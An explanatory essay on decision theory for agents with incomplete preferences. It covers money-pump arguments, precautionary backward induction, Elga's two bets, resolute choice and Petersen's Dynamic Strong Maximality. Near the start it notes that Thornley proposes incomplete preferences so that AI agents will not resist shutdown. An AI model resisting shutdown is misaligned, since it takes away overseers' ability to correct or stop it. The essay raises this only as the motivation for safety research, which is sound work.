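# Resolute or sophisticated choice for agents with incomplete preferences

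## What are incomplete preferences, and why does a series of choices make trouble for them?

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Someone torn between two careers may be in this position, as may a patient weighing a longer life against a healthier one. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out such preferences because its completeness axiom requires either a preference or indifference between any two options. Many economists and philosophers reject that axiom, and doing so causes little trouble for a single choice. Over a series of choices, however, an agent with incomplete preferences can take steps that each look reasonable and still end up with an option clearly worse than one available at the start.

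Decision theorists disagree about how such an agent should choose. Some think it should predict its later choices and reason backwards from them (sophisticated choice), while others think it should adopt a plan and keep to it (resolute choice). The disagreement also matters to AI safety, because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they will not resist being shut down.

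### Gaps and indifference

The definitions all start from one relation, weak preference. Write X ≿ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of expected utility theory, builds the other relations out of it:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both hold.
- Preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

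Completeness is the requirement that X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X for every pair, which amounts to a ban on gaps.

A gap looks a lot like indifference, since both relations are symmetric and in both cases the agent might choose either option. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference as a gap would not make an agent who satisfies expected utility theory any more exploitable. For the distinction to matter, gaps must differ from indifference in some further way, and the usual test is how the agent responds to a small change in one of the options. A souring of A, written A−, is just like A except that it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about. A sweetening, written A+, is certainly better in some such respect.

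Joseph Raz's example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, concerns a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist. If she is indifferent between the two, a signing bonus of a few hundred dollars from the law firm should make her prefer law, because law with the bonus is better than law without it, and law without it is exactly as good as the clarinet. Now suppose instead that she hears about the bonus and is as torn as she was before. She would rather have the law post with the bonus than without it, but she has no preference between either version and the clarinet. Her original attitude must therefore have been a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, though an enormous bonus might still make her prefer law.

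Gustafsson includes this insensitivity to small changes in his definition of "gap", and classifies any tie that the slightest souring would break as indifference. He also makes the substantive assumption that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.

### Why allow gaps at all?

The classic case against completeness is Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which calls the axiom "perhaps the most questionable" in utility theory. He thought that the other axioms also misdescribe real people, but that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal. Some comparisons concern situations a person will never face, and others are too complicated for anyone's intuition. People can also have rough rankings without exact ones. For example, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and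 a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery when those chances are swapped, and be unable to name any odds at which the two options are equal.

These reasons are not equally strong. Gustafsson argues that people can have preferences between options they never compare, because a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. In his analogy, a calculator can add without storing every sum. That seems right about comparisons nobody makes, but it doesn't cover the cocoa drinker, who has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

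Dropping completeness does not mean giving up utility functions. With the axiom in place, there is a function u such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility. Without it, Aumann obtained a representation that runs in one direction only:

- if X ≻ Y, then the expected utility of X is greater than that of Y;
- if X ∼ Y, then the two expected utilities are equal.

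*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) explains that an agent who maximises such a function will never choose an option when she prefers another available one. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because the function also ranks options that the agent leaves unranked. One admissible function puts the clarinet above law with the bonus, and another puts it below. Neither function is enough to identify the gaps in her preferences or all the options she might reasonably choose. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and restored it under stronger assumptions.

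Later theorists recovered the lost information by using a set of utility functions instead of one. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004), the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if X does at least as well as Y on every function in the set. The agent's preferences have a gap when X does better on some functions and Y does better on others. Evren compares such an agent to a coalition of people who act only on what none of them opposes.

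An agent might fail to rank two options because they are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2005) offers another explanation in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, which argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such things "on a par". Parity and incomparability concern the value of options, whereas a gap is an attitude of an agent, but someone who judges two careers to be on a par would naturally have a gap between them.

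Chang (2017) argues by elimination in *Hard Choices*, asking the reader to compare lemon sorbet with apple pie solely by how good each tastes to them right now. Neither tastes better. With whipped cream, the pie tastes better than it did plain, but still not better than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, or the improved pie would taste better than the sorbet. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, because people are the authorities on how things taste to them.

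This shows at most that the three familiar relations fail. To establish parity, Chang must also rule out incomparability, and her argument for that is more contested. She holds that practical reason reaches no conclusion between incomparable options and a person can only pick one arbitrarily, whereas people choose careers and homes as rational agents. On her account, two items on a par differ by some real amount, but the difference favours neither of them. Her second argument against incomparability is the Chaining Argument, which starts from the premise that Mozart is clearly comparable with a terrible sculptor. If the sculptor improves by tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, no step could turn comparability into incomparability, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable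 with", much as the paradox of the heap depends on the vagueness of "heap".

We can leave the dispute open when discussing the problem of sequences. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable, they pass the whipped-cream test, and choosing either one is not a mistake. Chang acknowledges that the problem described below arises for incomparable options too.

### A rule that works once

The textbook instruction to choose the best option doesn't help an agent whose preferences have gaps. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls this instruction Optimality, the rule that you should choose an option only if you weakly prefer it to every other. Our undecided musician, offered the clarinet and the law post, weakly prefers neither to the other, so Optimality doesn't permit her to choose either.

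The usual replacement is maximality, which permits an agent to choose an option if she strictly prefers no available alternative to it. If there are finitely many options and her strict preferences do not run in a circle, at least one option is always permitted. Bradley favours a stricter rule, but it gives the same answers whenever preferences are transitive. If she makes a single choice among the clarinet, law with the bonus and law without it, maximality permits the clarinet and law with the bonus but forbids law without it, which is surely right.

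Suppose she faces the same three options over two days. Let A be the law post with the bonus, A− the law post without it, and B the place in the orchestra. The firm's offer of A expires tonight. If she lets it lapse, she will choose between A− and B tomorrow. She knows all of this in advance. A decision tree is a diagram with a node for each choice. At node 1 she chooses between A and moving on, and at node 2 she chooses between A− and B. Her preferences are A ≻ A−, A ∥ B and A− ∥ B.

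| Plan | Outcome | Maximal among all three plans, seen from node 1? | Maximal among what remains at node 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept tonight | A | Yes | No longer available |
| Move on, then join the orchestra | B | Yes | Yes |
| Move on, then take the plain law post | A− | No: she prefers A | Yes |

The last row shows the problem. Maximality excluded A− only because A was available and she prefers A to A−. At node 2, A is no longer available, and she doesn't prefer any remaining option to A−. Letting the first offer lapse looks permissible, since she can then get B, which she doesn't consider worse than A. Taking A− over B seems permissible too. But together these choices leave her with the firm's post without the bonus, when she could have had both.

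Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and discusses Wlodek Rabinowicz's interpretation of it. Suppose the agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Giving up A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and giving up B for A− is an improvement on the second. Doing both in succession is a loss on either ranking, because both place A above A−. Rabinowicz concludes that a sequence can be irrational even if no step in it is. Gustafsson disagrees. He argues that people choose only steps, never sequences, and that a prohibition that applies to no individual step could not steer anyone away from the loss. If he is right, either one of the two steps or the agent's preferences must be mistaken.

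If she were indifferent between A and B instead of having a gap in her preferences, there would be no puzzle. She would prefer B to A−, so at node 2 she would join the orchestra. Chang makes the general point that however often people swap among equally good things, they end up with something as good as what they started with.

### Four ways of choosing

How an agent fares in this tree depends on how far it looks ahead and on what it does with what it sees.

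A *myopic* chooser judges each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make. The tree can be pictured as two trades. She holds A, and someone offers her B for it. She has a gap between A and B, so she may accept. Then someone offers her A− for B, and she may accept again because she has a gap there too. She doesn't notice that the two trades have left her with her original post minus the bonus.

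A *naive* chooser does look at the whole tree. At node 1 she compares the three plans, rejects the one that ends in A−, and may settle on the one that ends in B. But at node 2, where only B and A− remain, she chooses afresh, and maximality allows her to take A−, which she had ruled out at node 1.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she would choose at later nodes and uses those predictions to choose now, reasoning backward from the end of the tree (backward induction). At node 1 she therefore compares A with what she expects to happen if she moves on, rather than with what she would like to happen.

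A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and follows it at later nodes, even where she would otherwise choose differently. If she lets the first offer lapse as part of a plan to join the orchestra, she then joins the orchestra.

### What a money pump is meant to prove

The oldest money pumps concern preferences that run in a circle. In Gustafsson's version, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full post to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full post. Starting with the full professorship, the candidate pays $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer. A candidate who judges each swap on its own has to accept all three, because each brings a contract they strictly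 prefer.

Decision theorists call a pump *forcing* when rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. The single-souring pump is *non-forcing* because going along is never irrational, but it isn't required at every step either. (Gustafsson says only that neither choice is irrational when there is a gap, not that both are permitted, though he adds that the difference matters little.) The pump is a poor way to make money, since the victim may keep B at node 2, in which case the would-be exploiter has traded a B for an A with no particular gain.

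For Gustafsson, a money-pump argument shows that otherwise rational agents with certain preferences would, in some *possible* situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. The argument therefore holds even if deans like this one are rare or no one is ever swindled. The size of the loss doesn't matter either, and money stands in for anything the agent cares about. The agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone with better information is bad luck rather than a sign of irrationality. The agent's preferences must also stay fixed throughout, because they are what the argument is meant to test. An agent who escapes a pump only by changing its preferences has conceded the argument.

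By that standard, the single-souring pump does not show that incomplete preferences are irrational. The musician can keep all her preferences, including the gaps, and still avoid the loss by accepting A tonight or joining the orchestra tomorrow. An opponent of gaps needs a forcing pump to show irrationality, and Gustafsson offers a longer one designed to work even against agents who look ahead.

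## Is looking ahead and reasoning backwards enough to avoid loss?

Looking ahead does protect some agents. Take the job candidate whose preferences among three professorships run in a circle, and suppose the dean charges only for the last of the three swaps. The candidate holds the full professorship. The dean will offer the assistant post for it, then the associate post for that, then the full post again, minus a fee. Gustafsson starts from the last offer and works back:

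1. At the third offer, the candidate would swap the associate post for the full post, because the full post is preferable even with the fee.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with the full post minus the fee. The candidate likes the assistant post better than that, and would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with the assistant post, which the candidate prefers to the full post. The candidate accepts, refuses the next offer and pays nothing.

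In backward induction, the agent predicts her choice at a later node and then treats that node as if it were the outcome she would pick there.

Looking ahead and reasoning backwards doesn't defeat every pump. Suppose the dean instead opens by offering the full post minus the fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the candidate refuses again, there is a free choice between the assistant post and the full post. At the end, the candidate would take the assistant post. One step earlier, the candidate would take the associate post over the assistant post, so the first choice is between the full post minus the fee and the associate post. The candidate takes the full post and pays the fee, although refusing both offers would have made the full post available without it.

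That trap depends on a strict preference at every node. An agent with gaps does not supply one.

### What is still available

If the musician lets tonight's offer lapse, she will have to choose tomorrow between the plain law post (A−) and the orchestra (B), and she has a preferential gap between them. She could rationally choose either, so she has no single outcome to compare tonight with the law post and its bonus (A). Assigning probabilities to her own choice is unlikely to help. If she thinks she is as likely to take A− as B, then letting the offer lapse amounts to a fifty-fifty gamble between them, and someone with a preferential gap between A and B may well have one between A and that gamble too.

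Under backward induction, she normally isn't required to choose B tomorrow just because she has turned down A, which is better than A−. Backward induction relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option at a node is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from that node. By tomorrow she can no longer get A, so Gustafsson regards it as a sunk cost and holds that only her preferences between A− and B should guide her.

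The economist Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, built an argument for expected utility theory on a similar idea. He required behaviour to meet two conditions. An agent who reaches a later node should do what she would have done if the tree had started there. And the set of outcomes she may end up with should depend only on which outcomes the tree contains, not on how the tree arranges them. Hammond showed that anyone who meets both conditions chooses as if from a complete and transitive ranking, one that also satisfies the independence axiom. (Independence says, roughly, that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two is better.)

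The gaps in the musician's preferences prevent her from meeting both of Hammond's conditions. In a single choice among A, A− and B, maximality permits A and B, so the second condition requires her behaviour in the two-day tree to allow exactly those outcomes. The first condition allows her to choose either A− or B if she reaches the second day. If she may let the offer lapse, she may therefore end up with A−, and if she may not, she can't end up with B.

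Hammond's result concerns the ranking that someone could reconstruct from an agent's choices. If she may choose either of two options, the reconstruction counts them as equally good, even if she finds them impossible to compare and picks arbitrarily. So the argument allows her to feel torn, but not to treat both A and A− as permissible alternatives to B while preferring A to A−. Someone who defends preference gaps can reply that the tree's structure does matter, since it determines whether A is still available to rule out A−. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, again works with all finite trees and their continuations, so it isn't enough for a rule to do well only in convenient trees.

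### Precaution

Gustafsson keeps Decision-Tree Separability and changes the way the agent uses her predictions. Call an outcome of an option *allowed* if the agent could reach it from that option without choosing irrationally later. Under *precautionary backward induction*, it is irrational to choose X over Y if two things hold:

- some allowed outcome of X is worse than some allowed outcome of Y;
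- no allowed outcome of Y is worse than any allowed outcome of X.

If she accepts tonight, the only allowed outcome is A, but if she lets the offer lapse, both A− and B are allowed. A− is worse than A, and A is not worse than either A− or B. So she must accept tonight, and the single-souring pump fails.

This safety requires her to give up the orchestra. She could rationally have joined it if she had faced all three options at once, but now she may not take the only route to it. Precaution therefore also violates Hammond's second condition, since it leaves her only A where a single choice would have permitted A or B.

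Gustafsson supports the rule by asking what she would regret if she ended up with A−. It should be the first choice, he thinks, because that is when she turned down something she prefers to what she has. In the second choice she gave up only B, which she does not prefer to A−. From there he derives a narrower version of the rule, which covers cases like hers where the first choice is between a final outcome and one further node:

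1. Letting A lapse and then taking A− is an irrational sequence.
2. If a sequence is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of its steps is irrational.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, taking A− on the second day is not irrational, so letting A lapse must be.
4. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Letting A lapse is therefore irrational even if she goes on to join the orchestra.

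In some trees, precaution doesn't prevent loss, even though nothing forces the agent into it. In one that Gustafsson credits to Hammond, the first choice leads either to a choice between A− and B or to a choice between A and B−, where A− and B− are slightly worse versions of A and B. The rule forbids neither branch, and whichever one the agent takes, she may end up with something worse than what she passed up, either A− instead of A or B− instead of B.

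### Elga's two bets

Gaps can come from uncertainty as well as from values. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that such evidence supports only a range of probabilities, say 10% to 80%, that the next object will be toothpaste. An agent with this range naturally has a gap between accepting and refusing a bet if some probabilities in the range favour accepting and others favour refusing.

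Elga offers her two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows both offers are coming, cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and won't change her mind about H between the offers. If p is the probability of H, her four plans have the following results.

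| Plan | H true | H false | Expected value | Range for p from 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | $5 |
| Accept only Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Accept only Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |

Someone with a single probability p for H never refuses both bets, because she refuses Bet A only if p is at least 60% and Bet B only if p is at most 40%. With the range, though, each bet looks optional on its own. The agent may refuse Bet A, then refuse Bet B, and end up with nothing, when accepting both would have earned her $5 whether or not H is true. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this, and concludes that rationality requires exact probabilities.

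Precautionary backward induction does prevent the loss. If she refuses Bet A, her allowed outcomes are Bet B alone and no bets. If she accepts it, they are a sure $5 and Bet A alone. Taking no bets is worse than a sure $5. But no outcome of accepting is worse than any outcome of refusing, since it would have to be worse at every probability in her range. Bet B alone, for example, beats a sure $5 only if p is above 60%, and beats Bet A alone only if p is above 50%. So she must accept Bet A, and can no longer end up having refused both.

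But she must accept Bet A only because it came first. If the offers came in the opposite order, the same reasoning would require her to accept Bet B. If she made a single choice among the four plans, she could accept Bet B alone, but precaution rules out that plan whenever Bet A comes first. It seems odd that the order of the offers should determine which bet she must accept, since the order is not evidence about H.

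Elga considers other solutions. The agent could bet as though her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then she would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and it is hard to see why she should be so precise about the price when her evidence is too vague to fix a probability. Or refusing Bet A could narrow her range to 60–80%, so that she accepts Bet B, but her own refusal is no evidence about what is in the bag. Elga also rejects rules on which having refused Bet A matters to Bet B, for much the same reason that Gustafsson gives for separability: someone who cares only about money faces the same payoffs from Bet B whether she has refused Bet A or never heard of it.

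Some theorists accept the result that Elga calls absurd. He reports that Isaac Levi, a leading defender of imprecise probabilities, saw that his own rule could permit refusing both bets and accepted this. Elga admits that he has no further argument to offer someone who does the same.

Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that although refusing both bets is certainly worse than accepting both, the agent never gets to choose between those two plans. She controls only one bet at each node, so the ban on choosing a dominated option doesn't settle whether she may refuse both.

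Chandler also asks what happens if the agent looks ahead, remembers what she did and trusts her later self to be rational. She then never refuses both bets if she follows *maximin*, a popular rule that ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the range. With Elga's numbers, an agent who has accepted Bet A would accept Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. An agent who has refused Bet A would refuse Bet B, because $0 is better than Bet B's lowest expected value of −$7.50. Looking ahead, she sees that accepting Bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so she accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), Elga concedes that maximin escapes his criticisms, though he adds that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

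Foresight and self-trust are not enough, however, for an agent who follows maximality, unless she also adopts something like precaution. In Chandler's counterexample, the agent's set contains one probability function that is certain of H and one that is certain of its negation, and both give her even odds of accepting or refusing Bet B whatever she does about Bet A. On the function that is certain of H, refusing Bet A is worth $7.50 and accepting it is worth −$2.50. Refusing Bet A is therefore permissible, and so is refusing Bet B afterwards. (Chandler's printed calculation uses the other function, which favours accepting, but the conclusion still holds.)

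Maximin ranks every pair of options by a single number, so it won't help someone who wants to keep the gaps in her preferences. It doesn't rule out money pumps either. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the money-pump argument to agents with complete preferences who prefer betting on known odds. Suppose someone prefers a bet on heads to a bet that alien life exists, and a bet on tails to a bet that it doesn't, where all four bets have the same prize. She is about to learn whether "the coin landed heads" and "alien life exists" have the same truth value. If they do, each bet on the coin pays exactly what its rival pays. If they don't, the bet on alien life pays exactly what tails pays, and the bet against it pays exactly what heads pays. She will then like tails at least as much as heads, or heads at least as much as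 tails. If she likes tails at least as much, she no longer prefers heads to alien life, whichever answer she gets. If she likes heads at least as much, she no longer prefers tails to the bet against alien life, again whichever answer she gets. Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone who can foresee such a change in her preferences is open to a money pump.

### A pump for the cautious

Gustafsson's argument against gaps themselves relies on precaution. In his Precaution Money Pump, let A be the law post and B the orchestra, with no bonuses. A− is A less $1, A−− is A less $2, and B− is B less $1. A dollar or two makes no difference to how she compares law with music. She knows the whole decision tree in advance, and refusing any of the first three offers takes her to the next node.

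| Node | She can take | If she refuses, she may end up with | What precaution tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A or B− | (no further node) | Either is allowed, because she has a gap |
| 3 | B | A or B− | Take B: B− is worse than B, and A is not better |
| 2 | A−− | B | Either is allowed, because she has a gap |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Take A−: A−− is worse than A−, and B is not better |

She therefore takes A− at once and is a dollar poorer, although she could have refused three times and then taken A without paying. The pump is forcing because, on Gustafsson's account of rationality, it would be irrational for her to refuse the first offer. If small sums never close her preferential gaps, he can chain copies of the scheme together so that she pays a large amount at the start to avoid the rest.

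Arguments of this kind ordinarily use backward induction, which assumes that an agent would continue to choose rationally, and to trust herself to do so, even at nodes she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible, and Gustafsson gives a second proof that avoids it. Suppose first that she could reach all four nodes without choosing irrationally. She would then trust herself to choose A or B− at node 4, so refusing B at node 3 would violate precaution, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose next that she could rationally reach only the first three nodes. She would take B at node 3 and could rationally make either choice at node 2, so refusing at node 1 would violate precaution, which is again a contradiction. Finally, suppose that she could rationally reach node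 2 but no further. She would take A−− there, so refusing A− at node 1 would cost her a dollar and be irrational. She can therefore rationally reach only node 1.

### Could she simply choose well later?

The argument needs quite a few premises:

- Gaps survive small losses on either side. Without this there would be no gap between A−− and B, or between A and B−.
- Decision-Tree Separability holds.
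- Knowingly passing up an outcome and then taking a soured version of it is irrational as a sequence, and an irrational sequence must contain an irrational step (unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already irrational).
- The rationality of a choice does not depend on what the agent will in fact do later.
- She uses backward induction at nodes she can reach without irrational choices.
- Such a tree is possible, rational agents do not pay for what they could keep for free, and preferences that would make an otherwise rational agent do so are themselves irrational.

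Separability, the two claims about sequences, and the claim about later choices together imply precaution. Someone who finds precaution obvious can assume it directly, but many people will find it the strangest part. It implies that the musician should pay a dollar to protect herself from her own future choices, even though she can take B at node 3 and A at node 4. Nobody will make her take B−, and if she avoids it (and A−− at node 2), she loses nothing.

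Gustafsson considers a sharper version of this objection. Suppose that she always settles gaps by a tie-breaking rule, such as "choose music", and is certain she always will. In the original two-day tree, she can then let the law firm's offer lapse, confident that she will join the orchestra. He replies that his derivation of precaution makes no assumption about what she believes, so its premises should be no less plausible when she is certain. He suspects that the objection seems plausible because of a different thought, that it would be *irrational* for her to depart from the rule on the second day. That claim would block the derivation, but it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

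The reply is less decisive than it looks. Gustafsson allows that an agent's beliefs about her later choices can affect what it is rational to do now. If she has excellent grounds for expecting to choose B and then takes A−, she resembles someone who lost out through a false belief, and he treats losing to a better-informed exploiter as bad luck rather than irrationality. He can answer that she knew the whole tree, which is all his principle about sequences requires. But a critic may well say that the sequence is irrational only if she could also foresee how she would choose. On that view, an agent with a reliable tie-breaking rule does not need precaution, and nothing forces her to take A− in the four-node tree.

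The musician who has no such rule is in a harder position. If she looks ahead but rejects precaution, she isn't compelled to pay, but she may still take the losing path. If she accepts precaution, Gustafsson's money pump can make her pay. She could avoid both problems by letting tomorrow's choice depend on the offer she refuses tonight, but she would have to give up separability. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, and he considers separability likely false.

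## May an earlier plan decide what preference leaves open?

An agent who reasons backwards treats her later choices as facts to predict. In a 1990 book on dynamic choice, the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that she can do better by reaching a "cooperative arrangement" between her present and future selves, because the person choosing tomorrow is still her. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) draws a comparison with game theory, in which sophisticated choice is what the successive selves do when they don't cooperate, and resolute choice is any arrangement in which they do, whether or not the first self dictates it.

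Jaffray gives an example in which failing to cooperate costs money (the small sums here are illustrative). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent strongly dislikes betting on unknown odds. She can accept a bet now that pays $1 for sure, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball drawn is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Or she can wait for the coin toss and then choose between two bets. If the coin lands heads, one bet pays $100 on red and the other pays $100 on black plus $2 for sure. If it lands tails, the bets are the same except that yellow replaces black.

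The coin makes the chance of winning the first bet exactly one in three, whatever the mix. If she waits, she will bet on red to avoid the unknown odds. That bet also has a one in three chance of winning, but without the extra dollar. She foresees this, so she bets now. Yet she would have been a dollar better off, whatever happened, if she had waited and then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. A resolute agent can carry out that plan.

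The later self needs a reason to follow the earlier plan. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* reports that McClennen wanted a plan the agent could defend both when she makes it and when she carries it out, on the grounds that planning saves resources she values at both times. Jaffray adds that the selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. But any such cooperation means giving up separability, because the right choice after the coin toss then depends on parts of the tree she can no longer reach.

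Cooperation can require little of each self. In what Jaffray calls justifiable choice, the only promise each self makes is to take steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case. For the musician choosing between a law firm and an orchestra, keeping this promise would be enough to rule out the law post without its bonus. Under uncertainty, keeping it isn't always enough to avoid a dominated plan, because steps from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one.

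### Objections to keeping a plan

Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. On the most direct account, the agent carries out her plan even when she prefers not to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, since her preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about. A defender can answer that keeping the plan leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it, as in Jaffray's example. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but when the time comes to act, her alternative is to depart from it, which she prefers. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, explores the opposing idea that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even if it sometimes requires choosing against one's preferences.

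Two other accounts remove the conflict by holding that adopting a plan changes the agent, either making her prefer to carry it out or making her unable to do anything else. Gustafsson replies to the first that if she must change her preferences to escape a money pump, the original ones still look irrational, and to the second that people can usually abandon their plans. He also points out that adopting a plan with such effects is an extra option that the original tree doesn't contain, just as Odysseus has an extra option if his crew can tie him to the mast. If we add that option to the tree but make it unattractive enough that she won't take it, she is back in the original money pump.

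The agent might instead care about keeping to her plans, or about not losing to a money pump, for its own sake. McClennen once described this as a second-order preference. Gustafsson answers that anything she cares about already belongs among her ordinary preferences, so she would just be treating "A− when I could have had A" as a worse outcome than plain A−. He thinks caring about that difference is irrational, since A is by then a sunk cost.

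In an example from the economist Mark Machina, lost possibilities do seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, apparently because of what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat given without one. A comparable difference is harder to find between the plain law post and the same post after refusing a bonus.

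### A plan that only breaks ties

Most of this isn't needed in the musician's case. Suppose she lets the law post with its bonus (A) lapse because she plans to join the orchestra (B), and the next day she chooses B over the plain law post (A−). She has a preferential gap between B and A−, so her choice doesn't go against her preferences. Her preferences haven't changed, and she could still have taken A−. Only the complaint about sunk costs remains, because she rules out A− on the basis of an offer that has expired.

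Gustafsson's last account, which he draws from Rabinowicz, fits this case. Under the *Conservative Approach*, an agent follows the plan she has adopted unless she prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help someone with cyclic preferences, who will at some point strictly prefer to depart. Like a tie-breaking rule, the approach would block Gustafsson's argument against gaps only if departing from the plan were *irrational*. Gustafsson is unsure whether Rabinowicz claims this, and notes that Rabinowicz stresses only that it is rational to expect oneself to follow the plan.

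Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan at the last node of the Precaution Money Pump, the four-node tree in which a cautious musician pays a dollar to protect herself from her own later choices. The musician planned to refuse three offers and take A, and she can now have either A or B−. She never preferred the plan that ends in A to the plan that ends in B−. Presumably she passed over B− only because another plan would have given her B, and that reason lapsed once B was no longer available. Taking B− now would make her earlier refusal of B look irrational, but Gustafsson thinks that has no bearing on the present choice. In an online exchange, he makes the same point about A−, arguing that remembering A gives agents no reason to reject A− when no remaining option dominates it.

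The sunk-cost charge seems weaker here than usual. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive spoils an evening for money that is already gone. The musician gives up nothing she prefers by taking B, and separability itself allows her to take it. But she can't easily show that taking A− would be a mistake.

A planner can still ask why the mistake has to come before the choice of A−. Gustafsson blames the refusal of A, so he must condemn it even when she goes on to join the orchestra and loses nothing. She can instead blame the later choice of A−, which turns a harmless refusal into a loss, but she must then count A against A− even though A is no longer available.

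### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a precise rule with this effect, called Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). It starts from Strong Maximality, which Bradley proposed as a stricter form of maximality. Under Strong Maximality, an agent first eliminates every option to which she strictly prefers another, then any option she considers exactly as good as one already eliminated. The musician isn't indifferent between any two of her options, so for her Strong Maximality is the same as ordinary maximality.

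Under DSM, a plan is permissible at a node if and only if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node;
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

A plan that was acceptable earlier counts as more choiceworthy than one that wasn't. On the second day, A− and B both meet condition (a). On the first day, A excluded A− but not B, so condition (b) leaves only B.

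The same reasoning defeats the Precaution Money Pump:

| Node | Outcomes she can still reach | Maximal among these | What DSM allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | Refuse A− |
| 2 | A−−, B, A, B− | A, B | Refuse A−− |
| 3 | B, A, B− | A, B | Take B, or refuse it in order to take A |
| 4 | A, B− | A, B− | Take A, because B− was unacceptable at the start |

She pays nothing, and both A and B are permissible from the start. DSM also works in the tree where Gustafsson's precaution fails. In that tree, the first branch leads to a choice between A− and B, and the second to a choice between A and B−. She may take either branch, provided she then chooses B on the first or A on the second.

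Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if she never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even where her preferences merely allow it. He assumes only that her preferences never form a cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one, so they need not be transitive. He shows that, under this assumption, even a myopic agent who follows Strong Maximality can't be forced into a loss when she faces no uncertainty. This is consistent with Gustafsson's four-node pump, which is forcing only if rationality requires precaution.

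Merely permitted losses are harder to prevent. Petersen proves that DSM prevents them for a naive chooser who knows the whole tree. Any plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable as she follows it, and any plan she would accept later was already acceptable at the start. She can therefore reconsider at every node without harm. The result extends to uncertain events as long as their probabilities don't depend on what she plans to do afterwards.

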